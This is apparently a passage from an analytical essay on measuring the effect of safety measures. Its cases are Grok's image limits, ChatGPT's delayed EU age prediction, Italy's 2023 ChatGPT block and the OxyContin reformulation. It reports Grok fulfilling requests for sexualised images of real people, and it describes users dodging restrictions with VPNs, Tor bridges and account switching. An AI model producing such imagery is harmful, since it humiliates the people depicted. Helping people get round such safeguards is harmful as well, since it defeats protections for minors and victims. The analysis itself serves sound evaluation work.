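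*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) is the only academic measurement of the period after the limits. The researchers collected about two million public conversations with Grok and kept those in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. One annotator then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526.

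| Measurement | Dates | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 images | Person in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised image of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| Oh | One day in early January | Images posted in 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" image | 85% |
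| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Not given | Person in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | 50,041 conversations | Explicit request for intimate imagery of a real person, fulfilled | 3% |

The figures in the last column, which fall from a majority of images in early January to 3% in March, aren't directly comparable. The first four measurements cover overlapping days but range from 41% to 85%, so differences in definition and method can double the figure while the behaviour stays the same. Fontana and colleagues' definition is the narrowest, because it leaves out invented people and revealing pictures that the user had not explicitly asked for. Nobody has applied it to images from the peak. It would presumably have given a share below 65% then, but how far below is unknown.

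The denominators differ too. Fontana and colleagues divide by conversations in which Grok made an image, which were only 2.5% of the conversations they collected. Confirmed cases were 3.05% of these image conversations, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all the conversations. The researchers also had to drop 1,436 image conversations because the pictures were no longer available, and X may have removed some of the pictures for breaking its rules. If all of those conversations had been cases, the share would have been 5.8%. In 57 of the confirmed requests, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding these requests lowers the share to 2.94%.

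Fontana and colleagues state that their figure describes the period after the limits and can't show whether misuse had risen or fallen. Cases kept appearing during the five weeks they studied. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). This is a count of images the site was hosting, and without the date of each image, it doesn't show how many of them users made after January.

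### A fall before the announcement

AI Forensics' two figures come closest to a before-and-after comparison, because the same organisation used the same label for the same account both times. The figure fell from about half to below 10% in roughly two weeks. But the second sample dates from 13 and 14 January, and X announced its block on editing late on the 14th. An analyst who treated the announcement as the start of the safeguard would put the second sample in the "before" period and might conclude that the block had no effect.

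X said it had already implemented the block, so some or all of it may have been running a day or more earlier. The payment limit had been in force since 9 January. Either could have lowered the share, but so could several events unrelated to the safeguards. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and on 3 January Musk threatened consequences for people who used Grok to make illegal content. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its own investigation on 12 January. The publicity may have frightened some users off, though many other people learned of the tool from it.

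### The end of a fad

Companies usually impose emergency limits when activity is unusually high. Conger and colleagues found that Grok had posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days before X acted, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine. A surge this extreme usually subsides by itself as people get bored, which is another case of regression to the mean, but for a whole platform. Any measure introduced near the peak will then seem to have worked.

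A rough calculation shows how far Grok's image output could have fallen without any limits. The Times's totals work out at about 35,000 images a day before the surge and 490,000 a day during it. Suppose that users were still making 490,000 a day on 8 January, and that the excess over the earlier level would then have halved every three days. By 14 January Grok would have been posting about 149,000 images a day, a fall of 70%. The halving time is invented, and if interest faded more slowly, the limits would account for more of the fall. Daily counts from the first week of January would show whether the decline had begun before X acted.

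The end of the fad could also have changed what people asked for. If the millions who joined in were mostly copying the bikini joke, then once they left, the remaining users would be people who use Grok for other kinds of picture, and the sexualised share of images would fall along with the total. But if the curious left first and the committed abusers stayed, that share would rise even as the number of victims fell.

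### Who was left, and what a percentage hides

The payment limit changed who could make images. According to AI Forensics, verified users, who include paying subscribers, accounted for 22% of the account's images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. The mid-January figure therefore describes a different population from the one Bouchaud sampled.

This could account for the entire fall in the share. Suppose Grok made 1,000 images before the limit, 220 for paying users and 780 for free users. If 22 of the paying users' images and 508 of the free users' were sexualised, the overall share was 53%. Removing the free users leaves 22 out of 220, or 10%, even though paying users' behaviour hasn't changed. The first two "after" rows below compare this case with one in which paying users had the same sexualised share as free users before the limit. In the last row, the number of sexualised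 images stays the same while the number of other images grows. All the counts are invented.

| Situation | Images | Sexualised | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | 1,000 | 530 | 53% |
| After: paying users were always better behaved | 220 | 22 | 10% |
| After: paying users were the same as free users | 220 | 117 | 53% |
| After: same misuse, more ordinary use | 5,300 | 530 | 10% |

The third row has 78% fewer sexualised images than the first and the same share. In the fourth, the share improves as much as in the second, but the number of victims is the same as before. The share measures how likely a given image is to be abusive, but the count matters more to the people in the pictures. If half of Grok's images had been sexualised throughout, the surge would have raised the number from about 156,000 in nine days to 2.2 million without changing the percentage.

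The real paying users probably misused Grok more than those in the second row. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom users targeted, told Nolan that many of the accounts involved were already verified. That is one person's experience, but Fontana and colleagues also found persistent misuse after the limit. In their sample, 170 repeat requesters were responsible for 56% of the confirmed cases, and the nine most active accounts for 20%. Banning those nine accounts could have cut the measured rate from 3.05% to about 2.4%.

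Some indirect evidence suggests that the total number of images also fell a long way. Conger and colleagues report that the payment limit reduced the number significantly. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of messages to Grok at the turn of the year were requests for images, whereas Grok made images in only 2.5% of the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected. The ratio between these figures is not an estimate of the decline, because one counts requests and the other counts finished images, and the two teams collected their samples differently. Still, a tenfold gap would be surprising if image-making had continued at its January level.

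### Paying users and free users

For up to five days, from 9 to 14 January, free users could not use the Grok account's image tools, while paying users could still use them without the newly announced block. This makes free users the treated group and paying users a possible comparison group.

X's stated reason for treating subscribers differently, quoted by Kurtenbach, was that it could hold them accountable if they broke the law or its policies. AI Forensics argued that X had made money from the restriction when it could have removed the capability. On either account, X did not choose the groups for their similarity, and they differ in ways that matter for misuse. For example, subscribers have payment details on file, which may deter some of them from making illegal images.

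The number of completed images is a poor outcome measure for this comparison. Free users' images on the Grok account fell to almost nothing because X had switched the feature off, and showing that requires no control group. Data on attempts would be more useful, because xAI could see whether refused users gave up, kept asking, subscribed or used one of the tools that were still free, but outsiders don't have this data.

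If the analyst groups accounts by their current payment status, an offender who subscribed on 10 January would move from the free group to the paying group and make the limit look more effective than it was. Distillers who switched to exempt accounts would bias a study of Anthropic's rule in the same way. Sorting accounts by whether they were paying on 8 January would avoid this. The comparison could also understate the limit's effect if talk of prosecution frightened identifiable subscribers more than anonymous free users, because it would then have reduced misuse more in the paying group.

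### X and the standalone app

Products can be compared over a longer period, because Grok's app and website stayed less restricted than Grok on X after 14 January. Public visibility and the law probably both contributed to the difference. Pictures on X were public and had caused the outcry, while those on the app were private unless someone shared them. AI Forensics adds that the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce the risks they create, applied to X but not to Grok's own website and apps. Explicit material was also part of what xAI was selling on the website and apps.

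Outsiders can't count private use of Grok. AI Forensics examined 2,000 Grok conversations and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. But conversations that an outside group can obtain are unlikely to be typical of private use, and an explicit picture of an invented adult isn't the misuse at issue. The analysis also has no matching sample from before the limits.

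Even with complete counts, the app would be a bad control group. The fad took place in public replies on X, so sexualised images peaked there but may not have peaked on the app. If the number on X would have fallen from 100 to 40 without any limits, and fell to 30 with them, the limits prevented 10. But if the number on the app stayed flat, difference-in-differences would give an estimate of 70. People moving from X to the app would inflate the estimate further. Such displacement is plausible, since sharing increased elsewhere after a large deepfake site closed.

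Moving image generation from X to the app could still reduce harm. Fontana and colleagues explain that abusers once had to find a tool, supply a photo, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere. Grok on X combined these steps, so a single request could humiliate someone in front of their own followers. A user who makes the same picture on the app has to publish it separately, and some won't bother. Counting all images made would not capture that benefit, while counting only those posted on X would leave out images kept private or posted elsewhere.

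### Blocked and unblocked countries

Researchers could in principle compare Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok altogether days before X's announcement, with countries that did not. They could also compare countries with and without X's own narrower location block, which covered generating images of real people in revealing clothing where the law forbids that. Because X's block on editing real photos applied in every country, this second comparison would estimate only what the location block added to the worldwide one.

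Governments and existing laws determined the order in which countries got the location block. A country with a law against such images may also have more active police, more press coverage and users who are more worried about being caught. If misuse was already falling faster there, a comparison with other countries would overstate the block's effect. A country might also have acted because its problem was unusually bad. Misuse there could then fall more steeply as it returned to normal, which would lead to the same error.

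Outsiders also lack basic data on where X applied the block, when it took effect in each place, and what location X assigned to each request. Public posts seldom give reliable information about their authors' locations. The victim may live in a different country from the requester, and a block in the victim's country does not stop a request from abroad. There may also be only a few countries to compare.

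### What the figures support and what the logs could settle

The published evidence supports the claim that Grok's public account was producing far less sexualised imagery by mid-January than at the start of the month. If about half of the account's images met AI Forensics' definition at the peak and the share then fell below 10%, the number of such images dropped by more than 80%, even before allowing for the fall in total images. The two limits also had effects visible without a control group. Free users went from making most of the account's images to almost none. After 14 January, Conger and colleagues report, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still made some other revealing pictures.

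None of this shows how much of the fall each limit caused, or whether people made fewer such images across all of Grok's products. The second question is now in court, after Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia argues that X's January statements were misleading because users could still make the images on the app and website. xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten protections, and a steep fall on X is compatible with both positions.

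Later outside data will not resolve the matter, because the safeguards kept changing. In June the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada noted that the companies had added safeguards since the scandal broke and had committed to more, but its investigation had found the existing ones insufficient, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

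Researchers could use the company's own logs to separate the immediate effect of the payment limit from the decline that was already under way. They would first establish the minute at which each limit took effect, then compare hourly counts before and after it. Because a fad fades over days, a sudden drop at that minute would point to the limit. The same method would work for the block on editing, even though it reached every user of the account at the same time. It would be of little use for effects that took weeks to develop, because estimating what would have happened without the limit would then depend on how quickly the fad would have ended.

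xAI could also run one unchanged classifier over the stored images from December to March and publish both the count and the share. It could follow everyone who had requested a sexualised picture of a real person by 8 January, across X, the app and the website, and report how many stopped, subscribed or moved. This would replace the guesses about displacement within its own products. The logs would not show who went to another company's tool, and they would seldom prove whether the person pictured had agreed.

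Fontana and colleagues applied for such data under the Digital Services Act in late 2025, but X refused. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X also blocked work on sexualized images by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems. The European Commission is better placed to get the data, because in January it ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) indicates that the Commission's investigation was still unresolved on 3 December, four weeks before that order was due to expire.

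## ChatGPT's age prediction, introduced later in the European Union

On 20 January 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had begun estimating which accounts belong to people under 18 and restricting the content shown to those accounts. OpenAI planned to extend this to the EU within weeks but still had not done so in August. The safeguard most directly affects minors' exposure to sensitive content. This is only partly misuse, since a 15-year-old who asks for violent role play is not usually trying to harm anyone. The case matters here because one large region went without the safeguard for months while most of the world had it.

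### A launch with no published EU date

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how use changes over time and the owner's stated age. If it estimates that the owner may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence, depictions of self-harm, risky viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent role play. ChatGPT also applies these restrictions when the estimate is uncertain.

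Adults can have them lifted by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company. Persona may instead ask for a government ID, and in Italy it may ask for both, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Once someone has passed the check, OpenAI stops predicting that person's age.

In January, OpenAI promised an EU launch "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements". In April, its staff told European child-safety organisations that the system was not yet available in the EU but would be soon, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026). Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* found the January promise still on the help page on 18 August, 30 weeks after the launch elsewhere. A later version of the page drops the promise without giving a start date, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one anywhere else. Outsiders therefore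 cannot date the end of the gap, although OpenAI could do so from its logs.

OpenAI has not published any estimate of the system's effect either. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it promises to measure and publish what it learns, and points to new laboratory tests of how its models handle difficult requests from teenagers. The best available figure on accuracy is from a press report in The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal as saying that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would leave about 12 million without the protections.

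### Finding the same teenagers in both regions

Teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up already had extra protections before January. Age prediction could help only teenagers who had given an adult age or none, and an analyst has to identify them both in the EU and elsewhere. The obvious way is to run the prediction model on EU accounts without acting on the results. European privacy law may not allow that, and this legal question could have contributed to the launch delay.

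The analyst could instead compare exposure across all accounts, but minors are only about a ninth of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If they accounted for a ninth of the exposure and the safeguard cut theirs by 30%, the overall figure would fall by 3.3%. It would also fall whenever the model restricted an adult by mistake, and that drop would look like protection of minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version and reluctant to give up their privacy to get out.

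If OpenAI did score EU accounts in the background, it should use one frozen version of the model for the whole study. OpenAI says it keeps refining the live model, which could therefore predict that different people are under 18 in February and July. Adults who pass Persona's check should stay in the group they started in, because removing them only where the safeguard is running would make the two regions' groups less alike.

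### Was the EU a fair comparison?

OpenAI delayed the EU launch because of regulation, not because of how European teenagers behaved, which makes the delay more useful for comparison than one caused by targeting. But the regulation could also affect the outcome directly. Il Sole 24 Ore's *ChatGPT prepares to predict user age so OpenAI separates adults and minors* places the system under the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, and notes that European authorities were already pressing for age checks. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) reports that on 31 August the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the act's strictest tier, with four months to comply. The new duties cover the protection of minors and users' mental health, according to the German broadcaster DW. If OpenAI tightened other protections in Europe while preparing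 to comply, exposure there would have fallen even without age prediction, and a comparison with Europe would understate the safeguard's effect.

School calendars could produce a difference between regions even if age prediction had no effect. OpenAI told the April meeting that learning is the most common reason young people use ChatGPT, so their use presumably follows the school year. On 20 January many Australian students were still on summer holiday, and by early February they were back in class. Most American students are off from June, while the summer holiday in Bavaria starts around the beginning of August. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would help account for this, but the number of teenagers using ChatGPT may have changed a great deal in a year.

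A classifier that recognises descriptions of self-harm in English may miss more of them in Finnish. This matters little if the error is constant and the analyst compares percentage changes within each language, but an update that improves only the Finnish detector would make exposure in Finland appear to rise. News coverage also differs between countries. *Kritik an KI-Chatbot*, published in the regional German newspaper MOZ, reported a test that found gaps in ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. A story like that can prompt parents in one country to act while parents elsewhere never hear of it.

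ChatGPT itself changed on different dates in different places. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that on 13 July people in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, regained access to ChatGPT through WhatsApp, where they do not need an account. A teenager who switched to WhatsApp would drop out of any analysis based on accounts. On 18 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which gave under-18s stricter rules on romantic language and emotional dependence. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected the worldwide rollout to take two weeks. Because the launch changed the effect of being classified as a minor, the cleanest period for comparison ends on 17 August.

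Comparing neighbouring countries inside and outside the EU reduces some of these problems. OpenAI's notice made an exception only for the EU, so Britain and Switzerland presumably got age prediction in January. British teenagers are more like Irish teenagers than American ones in language and school calendar, and German-speaking Swiss teenagers could be compared with Austrians. However, Britain has its own online safety law, so regulation could still affect the comparison with Ireland.

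Seven months is long enough to measure something common, such as violent role play, but short for rare harms. Suppose 20 EU teenagers a month needed hospital treatment after following a dangerous challenge they discussed with ChatGPT. Over four weeks, the delay OpenAI first implied, chance alone could easily move the count by 9 in either direction, or 45%. Over seven months the expected total would be 140, and chance could move it by about 23, or 17%. OpenAI could not detect the effect of a filter that prevented a tenth of these injuries, even if it found every case.

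### Why millions of users are not millions of observations

Accounts in one region share the same holidays, headlines and laws, so, like the accounts in one distillation network, they are not independent. For a region with n accounts, the uncertainty in the average has two parts:

variance of the average = σ²(region) + σ²(account) / n

The first part comes from events that affect the whole region at once, and it stays the same however many accounts there are. The second comes from differences between individual accounts, and it shrinks as n grows.

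Suppose 50 in every 10,000 accounts see sensitive content in a month, and the region has 10 million accounts. The standard error from differences between accounts alone is about 0.2 per 10,000. But if regional events typically shift the figure by 3 per 10,000 relative to other places, the real standard error is about 3. A gap of 4 would look conclusive by the first calculation, at 18 standard errors, but it is only 1.3 standard errors by the second, and a school holiday could easily explain it.

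Treating the EU's 27 member countries separately gives somewhat more information than treating the EU as one region, because their holidays and news differ. But the countries share EU law, and a single decision by OpenAI delayed the rollout in all of them, so they count as fewer than 27 independent observations.

### Building a synthetic Britain

When only one region gets a measure, researchers often use a method called synthetic control. They combine several comparison regions into a weighted average that matches the treated region's past as closely as possible. Here, Britain could be the treated region and EU countries the comparison regions, or "donors".

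Let Y₁ₜ be Britain's figure in month t and Yⱼₜ the figure for EU country j. The analyst gives each EU country a weight wⱼ. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. The computer then finds the weights that make this sum as small as possible over the months before the launch:

Σₜ (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²

After the launch, the weights stay fixed, and the estimated effect in month t is Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ. The invented figures below show how many of every 10,000 accounts were exposed to sensitive content. January is omitted because the rollout was under way.

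| Country | October | November | December | February |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Britain | 45 | 50 | 49 | 40 |
| Ireland | 40 | 48 | 44 | 42 |
| Netherlands | 60 | 56 | 64 | 58 |
| Poland | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

A weighted average of Ireland (three quarters) and the Netherlands (one quarter) matches Britain's figures exactly from October to December, so Poland gets no weight. In February the same average is 0.75 × 42 + 0.25 × 58 = 46. Britain's actual figure was 40, so the estimated effect is −6.

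Real data never fit this well, and a close fit can be misleading. With 27 donors and only three earlier months, an analyst can find weights that reproduce Britain's random ups and downs, which don't help predict February. Matching a year or two of weekly figures would be a much harder test. If no mixture of donors can match Britain's figures over that period, the analyst should not use the method.

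### Placebo tests and the smallest possible p-value

To judge whether −6 is unusual, the analyst repeats the exercise on countries that did not get the safeguard. For example, the analyst pretends that Ireland got it in January, builds a synthetic Ireland from the other 26 EU countries, leaving Britain out, and records how far the real Ireland departs from it in February. Doing the same for every EU country gives 27 placebo gaps. Analysts usually divide each country's gap after the launch by its typical gap before it, so that a country that is hard to match does not seem to show a large effect.

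The p-value is Britain's place in the ranking divided by the number of countries. If Britain's result is the most extreme of the 28, p = 1/28, or about 0.04. If three EU countries have results at least as extreme, p = 4/28, or 0.14. With only ten usable donor countries, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, so even a large effect could not be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

OpenAI did not choose at random which countries got age prediction first, so this p-value describes how much Britain stands out but lacks the stronger justification that random assignment would give it. The test could also mistake an EU-wide shock for an effect of age prediction. If the European Commission announced something that frightened parents across the EU, all 27 donors would shift together while Britain stayed the same. The placebo comparisons are all within the EU, so the shock would mostly cancel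 out of them, and Britain would look exceptional for a reason unrelated to age prediction. It can help to pretend that the launch happened a year earlier and check whether Britain drifted away from its synthetic version then. If it often drifted by 5 or 6, the real estimate would be unconvincing.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Regional restrictions have already led to measurable evasion. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country around the start of April 2023, and the service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The block covered the whole service rather than only misuse, but it began suddenly and other European countries kept access.

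*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examines whether people got around Italy's block on ChatGPT. It uses a version of synthetic control that estimates trends shared by many countries and how strongly Italy normally follows each one. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be somewhere else, rose significantly on the first working day after the block, then faded over the next three days. Ordinary use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, barely changed. But use of Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points for people whose access is blocked, rose on the first working day and stayed higher.

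Searches may have faded because users had found a method of evasion that worked, since someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to search for one again. A company that tracked only searches could therefore mistake continued evasion for users giving up within a week.

Evasion also complicates estimates of the block's effect on programmers. *Beyond Code* (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare Italian programmers with those in other countries, and limited one analysis to the first week, before many people had time to evade the block. It estimated an 8.7% fall in productivity. The short window probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because Tor bridge use was already up on the first working day. If a quarter of the affected programmers had kept full access, and were otherwise like the rest, the fall among those who lost access would have been 8.7% / 0.75 = 11.6%.

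Even that would not be the effect of losing all AI help. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy. Programmers could switch to it without hiding their location.

### Age checks on American pornography sites

Lang and colleagues studied US state laws that require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, a restriction closer to age prediction. They used synthetic control to compare Google searches in states with and without such laws. Searches for a large site that complied fell, while searches for a large site that did not comply and for VPNs rose.

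Tracking all three is the most useful part of the design, but the percentage changes must be compared carefully because the search terms are not equally popular. Suppose a law cuts monthly searches for the complying site by 40%, from 1,000 to 600, and raises those for its rival by 50%, from 200 to 300. The rise is larger in percentage terms, but it could account for at most a quarter of the lost searches. Search data also cannot separate minors from adults who would rather not upload an ID, so a fall in searches is weak evidence that the law protected children. Whether moving to a less regulated site leaves people worse off is a separate question, which comes up again with the closure of a large deepfake site.

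VPNs add a less obvious error. When someone in Texas searches through a VPN, Google may record the search in another state. Some of the apparent fall in Texas would then be searches that people there still made but Google counted elsewhere.

### When the recorded location is false

That error can ruin an analysis of a company's own logs. Imagine 1,000 teenage accounts in Britain and 1,000 in the EU. In each region, 800 accounts have 5 sensitive exposures a month and 200 heavy users have 30, for an average of 10. Age prediction starts in Britain and cuts exposure by 40% wherever it applies. The 200 British heavy users turn on VPNs, appear to be in France and still have 30 exposures a month.

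| How accounts are grouped | Britain before | Britain after | EU before | EU after | Estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| By current location | 10 | 3 | 10 | 13.3 | −10.3 |
| By location before the announcement | 10 | 8.4 | 10 | 10 | −1.6 |

Grouping accounts by current location gives an estimated reduction of 10.3 exposures per account, more than the original 10. Each move counts twice, as when distillers switch accounts, because it lowers the count in one group and raises it in the other. X's location blocks on Grok would cause the same error if requests were sorted by apparent location.

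Grouping accounts by where they were before the announcement removes this error. It estimates the effect of assignment, which is the effect of being in a place that was due to get the safeguard, whether or not the user later avoided it. Here that effect is a drop of 1.6, or 16%. A company needs this figure to know how the launch affected existing users.

The analyst can also estimate how well the safeguard worked on those who stayed under it:

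effect on accounts that stayed covered = effect of assignment / difference in the share covered

In the example, the safeguard covered 80% of the accounts assigned to Britain and none of those assigned to the EU, so the answer is −1.6 / 0.8 = −2, which is the correct 40% reduction from 5 exposures to 3. This result applies only to the lighter users and doesn't show what would have happened to the heavy users if they had been unable to leave. The division also assumes that the launch did not change the behaviour of those who escaped the safeguard, for example by making them more cautious.

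Each ChatGPT account could reasonably be labelled by its main location in late 2025. OpenAI had already discussed its plans for age prediction, but few people could have known that the EU would be exempt at first. Some labels would still be wrong, because people travel and some already used VPNs. If a share a of the accounts labelled British belonged to the untreated group, and a share b of those labelled EU belonged to the treated group, the estimate would be the true effect multiplied by 1 − a − b. With errors of 5% and 3%, it would be 8% too small. This error is modest and fairly predictable, provided that the mistakes are unrelated to how much sensitive content people see.

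Accounts opened after the announcement have no location on record from before it. A new account that appears to be in France could belong to a French teenager or to a British one avoiding the restrictions. OpenAI could look for a jump in EU sign-ups after 20 January, particularly among accounts set to English or active during British school breaks, and report new accounts separately. It would also have to check which accounts were eligible, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, another help page, implies that age prediction does not apply to every account.

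## Reformulated OxyContin and the closure of MrDeepfakes

An AI provider's logs still record the activity of users who switch accounts or turn on a VPN, but not of those who move to another company's product. A safeguard can therefore appear to work in those logs while total misuse stays the same or rises. Researchers have looked for misuse that moved elsewhere in two cases from outside the AI companies. In 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin across the United States with a version that was harder to abuse. Misuse of OxyContin fell, and heroin deaths rose. In 2025 MrDeepfakes, one of the largest known websites for sexual deepfakes, closed a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against such images, and posting rose on other forums.

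### A new pill for the whole country

OxyContin contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, which a whole pill releases over 12 hours. People who crushed the original pills could snort or inject the full dose at once. The reformulated pills turned gummy when crushed, but people could still swallow too many. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) reports that Purdue stopped shipping the old pills on 5 August 2010 and shipped only new ones from 9 August, without public notice. The price did not change.

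Every state got the reformulated pill at about the same time, so there were no states without it to use as a comparison group. Other measures against opioid misuse also began around then, such as state databases to track opioid prescriptions and Florida's effort to close its "pill mills", clinics that supplied opioids with little scrutiny.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, got around this by comparing states according to how much the change could affect them. In a national survey from 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in places like Rhode Island. Their model is:

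Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × Oxyₛ + eₛₜ

Y is heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and Oxy is the state's misuse rate before the change. The state, year and noise terms (α, γ and e) work as in the model for stepped-wedge trials. The result of interest is δ, the number of extra deaths that go with one more percentage point of earlier misuse. An invented example with two states shows how it works:

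| State | Earlier misuse | Heroin deaths before | Heroin deaths after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High exposure | 1.0% | 1.0 | 3.6 | +2.6 |
| Low exposure | 0.5% | 1.0 | 2.4 | +1.4 |

An extra half percentage point of misuse goes with 1.2 more deaths per 100,000, so δ is 2.4. Extending the same line to a state with no misuse gives a rise of 0.2 deaths per 100,000. By this estimate, the new pill caused 1.2 of the 1.4 extra deaths per 100,000 in the low-exposure state.

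The design assumes that without the new pill, high-misuse and low-misuse states would have followed parallel trends. The last step in the example also assumes that the line stays straight down to zero misuse, but it may not be straight, and no real state had zero misuse. The year terms absorb any effect that was the same everywhere. If dealers who expanded in Rhode Island began selling in Illinois too, heroin deaths would rise in both, and δ would be too small.

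An AI company that applies a classifier to every account on the same day could use this design to compare countries with different prior levels of the targeted misuse. It should measure those levels well before the launch to limit regression to the mean.

### Less OxyContin, more heroin

Alpert and colleagues first checked that the new pill had reduced misuse of OxyContin. Nationally, self-reported misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. In the quarter of states where misuse had been highest, it fell by nearly half between the 2008–09 and 2012–13 surveys, while it rose slightly in the quarter where it had been lowest.

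Regression to the mean could explain part of that pattern. For each extra percentage point of misuse before the reformulation, the rate fell 0.8 points from its 2008–09 level, but only 0.4 points from its level in either of the two earlier surveys. Misuse in the worst states may have been unusually high just before the change, or it may have been rising until the new pill stopped the increase.

The heroin result is less open to this objection. Before 2010, heroin deaths were almost uncorrelated with OxyContin misuse across states (0.019), and they followed the same trend in high-misuse and low-misuse states. From 2011, they rose faster in states where misuse had been higher. By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Using only the 2004–05 survey to measure earlier misuse gave an estimate of 2.7, so a temporary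 peak in misuse just before the reformulation cannot account for the result.

Other opioid policies are also an unlikely explanation. General painkiller misuse did not predict the rise in heroin deaths once the model included OxyContin misuse. Leaving out Florida, along with Kentucky and West Virginia, where many of the Florida pills reportedly ended up, reduced the estimate only to 2.2. Heroin prices did not fall faster in high-misuse states. A medical review had objected that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues do find a slight rise in deaths from 2007, but such a slow rise does not explain why the trend turned so sharply when the pill changed.

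Dividing the 2.5 extra deaths by the 0.8-point fall in misuse gives the researchers' figure of 3.1 heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point of OxyContin misuse that the new pill removed. With the smaller fall of 0.4 points, the figure would be about 6. The researchers also estimate that the new pill caused up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between real states because it depends on extending the line to a state with no misuse, as in the invented example.

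The effect on total overdose deaths is harder to establish. Deaths from prescription opioids were already rising faster in high-misuse states before 2010, so the researchers had to estimate how that trend would have continued. They found no significant change in the total, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest increase or decrease.

### Dating the change to a month

Evans and colleagues used monthly data to find when the trends changed. For every possible break date from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the months before and another to the months after, then chose the date at which using two curves improved the fit most. That date was August 2010, the month of the switch, for oxycodone prescriptions and September for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the US government tracks showed a significant downward break in that quarter, so a general crackdown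 on opioids is a poor explanation.

They then divided the states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths were each above or below the median before the switch. Heroin deaths climbed fastest where both had been high. In the other three groups, combined deaths from heroin and prescription opioids grew more slowly than before, so the new pill may have saved lives there at first. The difference between the two groups with high oxycodone shipments was statistically significant (p = 0.014). People seem to have replaced OxyContin with heroin most readily where heroin was already easy to get.

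The researchers found no statistically significant break in combined heroin and opioid deaths nationally. That result is compatible with one-for-one replacement but also with a small net rise or fall in deaths, so it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's summary that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented.

### The long run and the FDA's review

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found evidence against the hope that the new pill would eventually reduce deaths by preventing new addictions. Deaths involving fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, began rising faster in high-exposure states in 2013. Cocaine deaths followed a similar path, and most of the extra ones also involved synthetic opioids. More people in those states also entered treatment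 for heroin for the first time, which is hard to reconcile with fewer people becoming dependent.

They argue that the new pill enlarged the illegal market and that dealers met the demand with fentanyl, which they also mixed into other drugs. On this account, some of the people who died had never misused OxyContin. The researchers estimate that the change raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, when the rate was more than double what it would otherwise have been.

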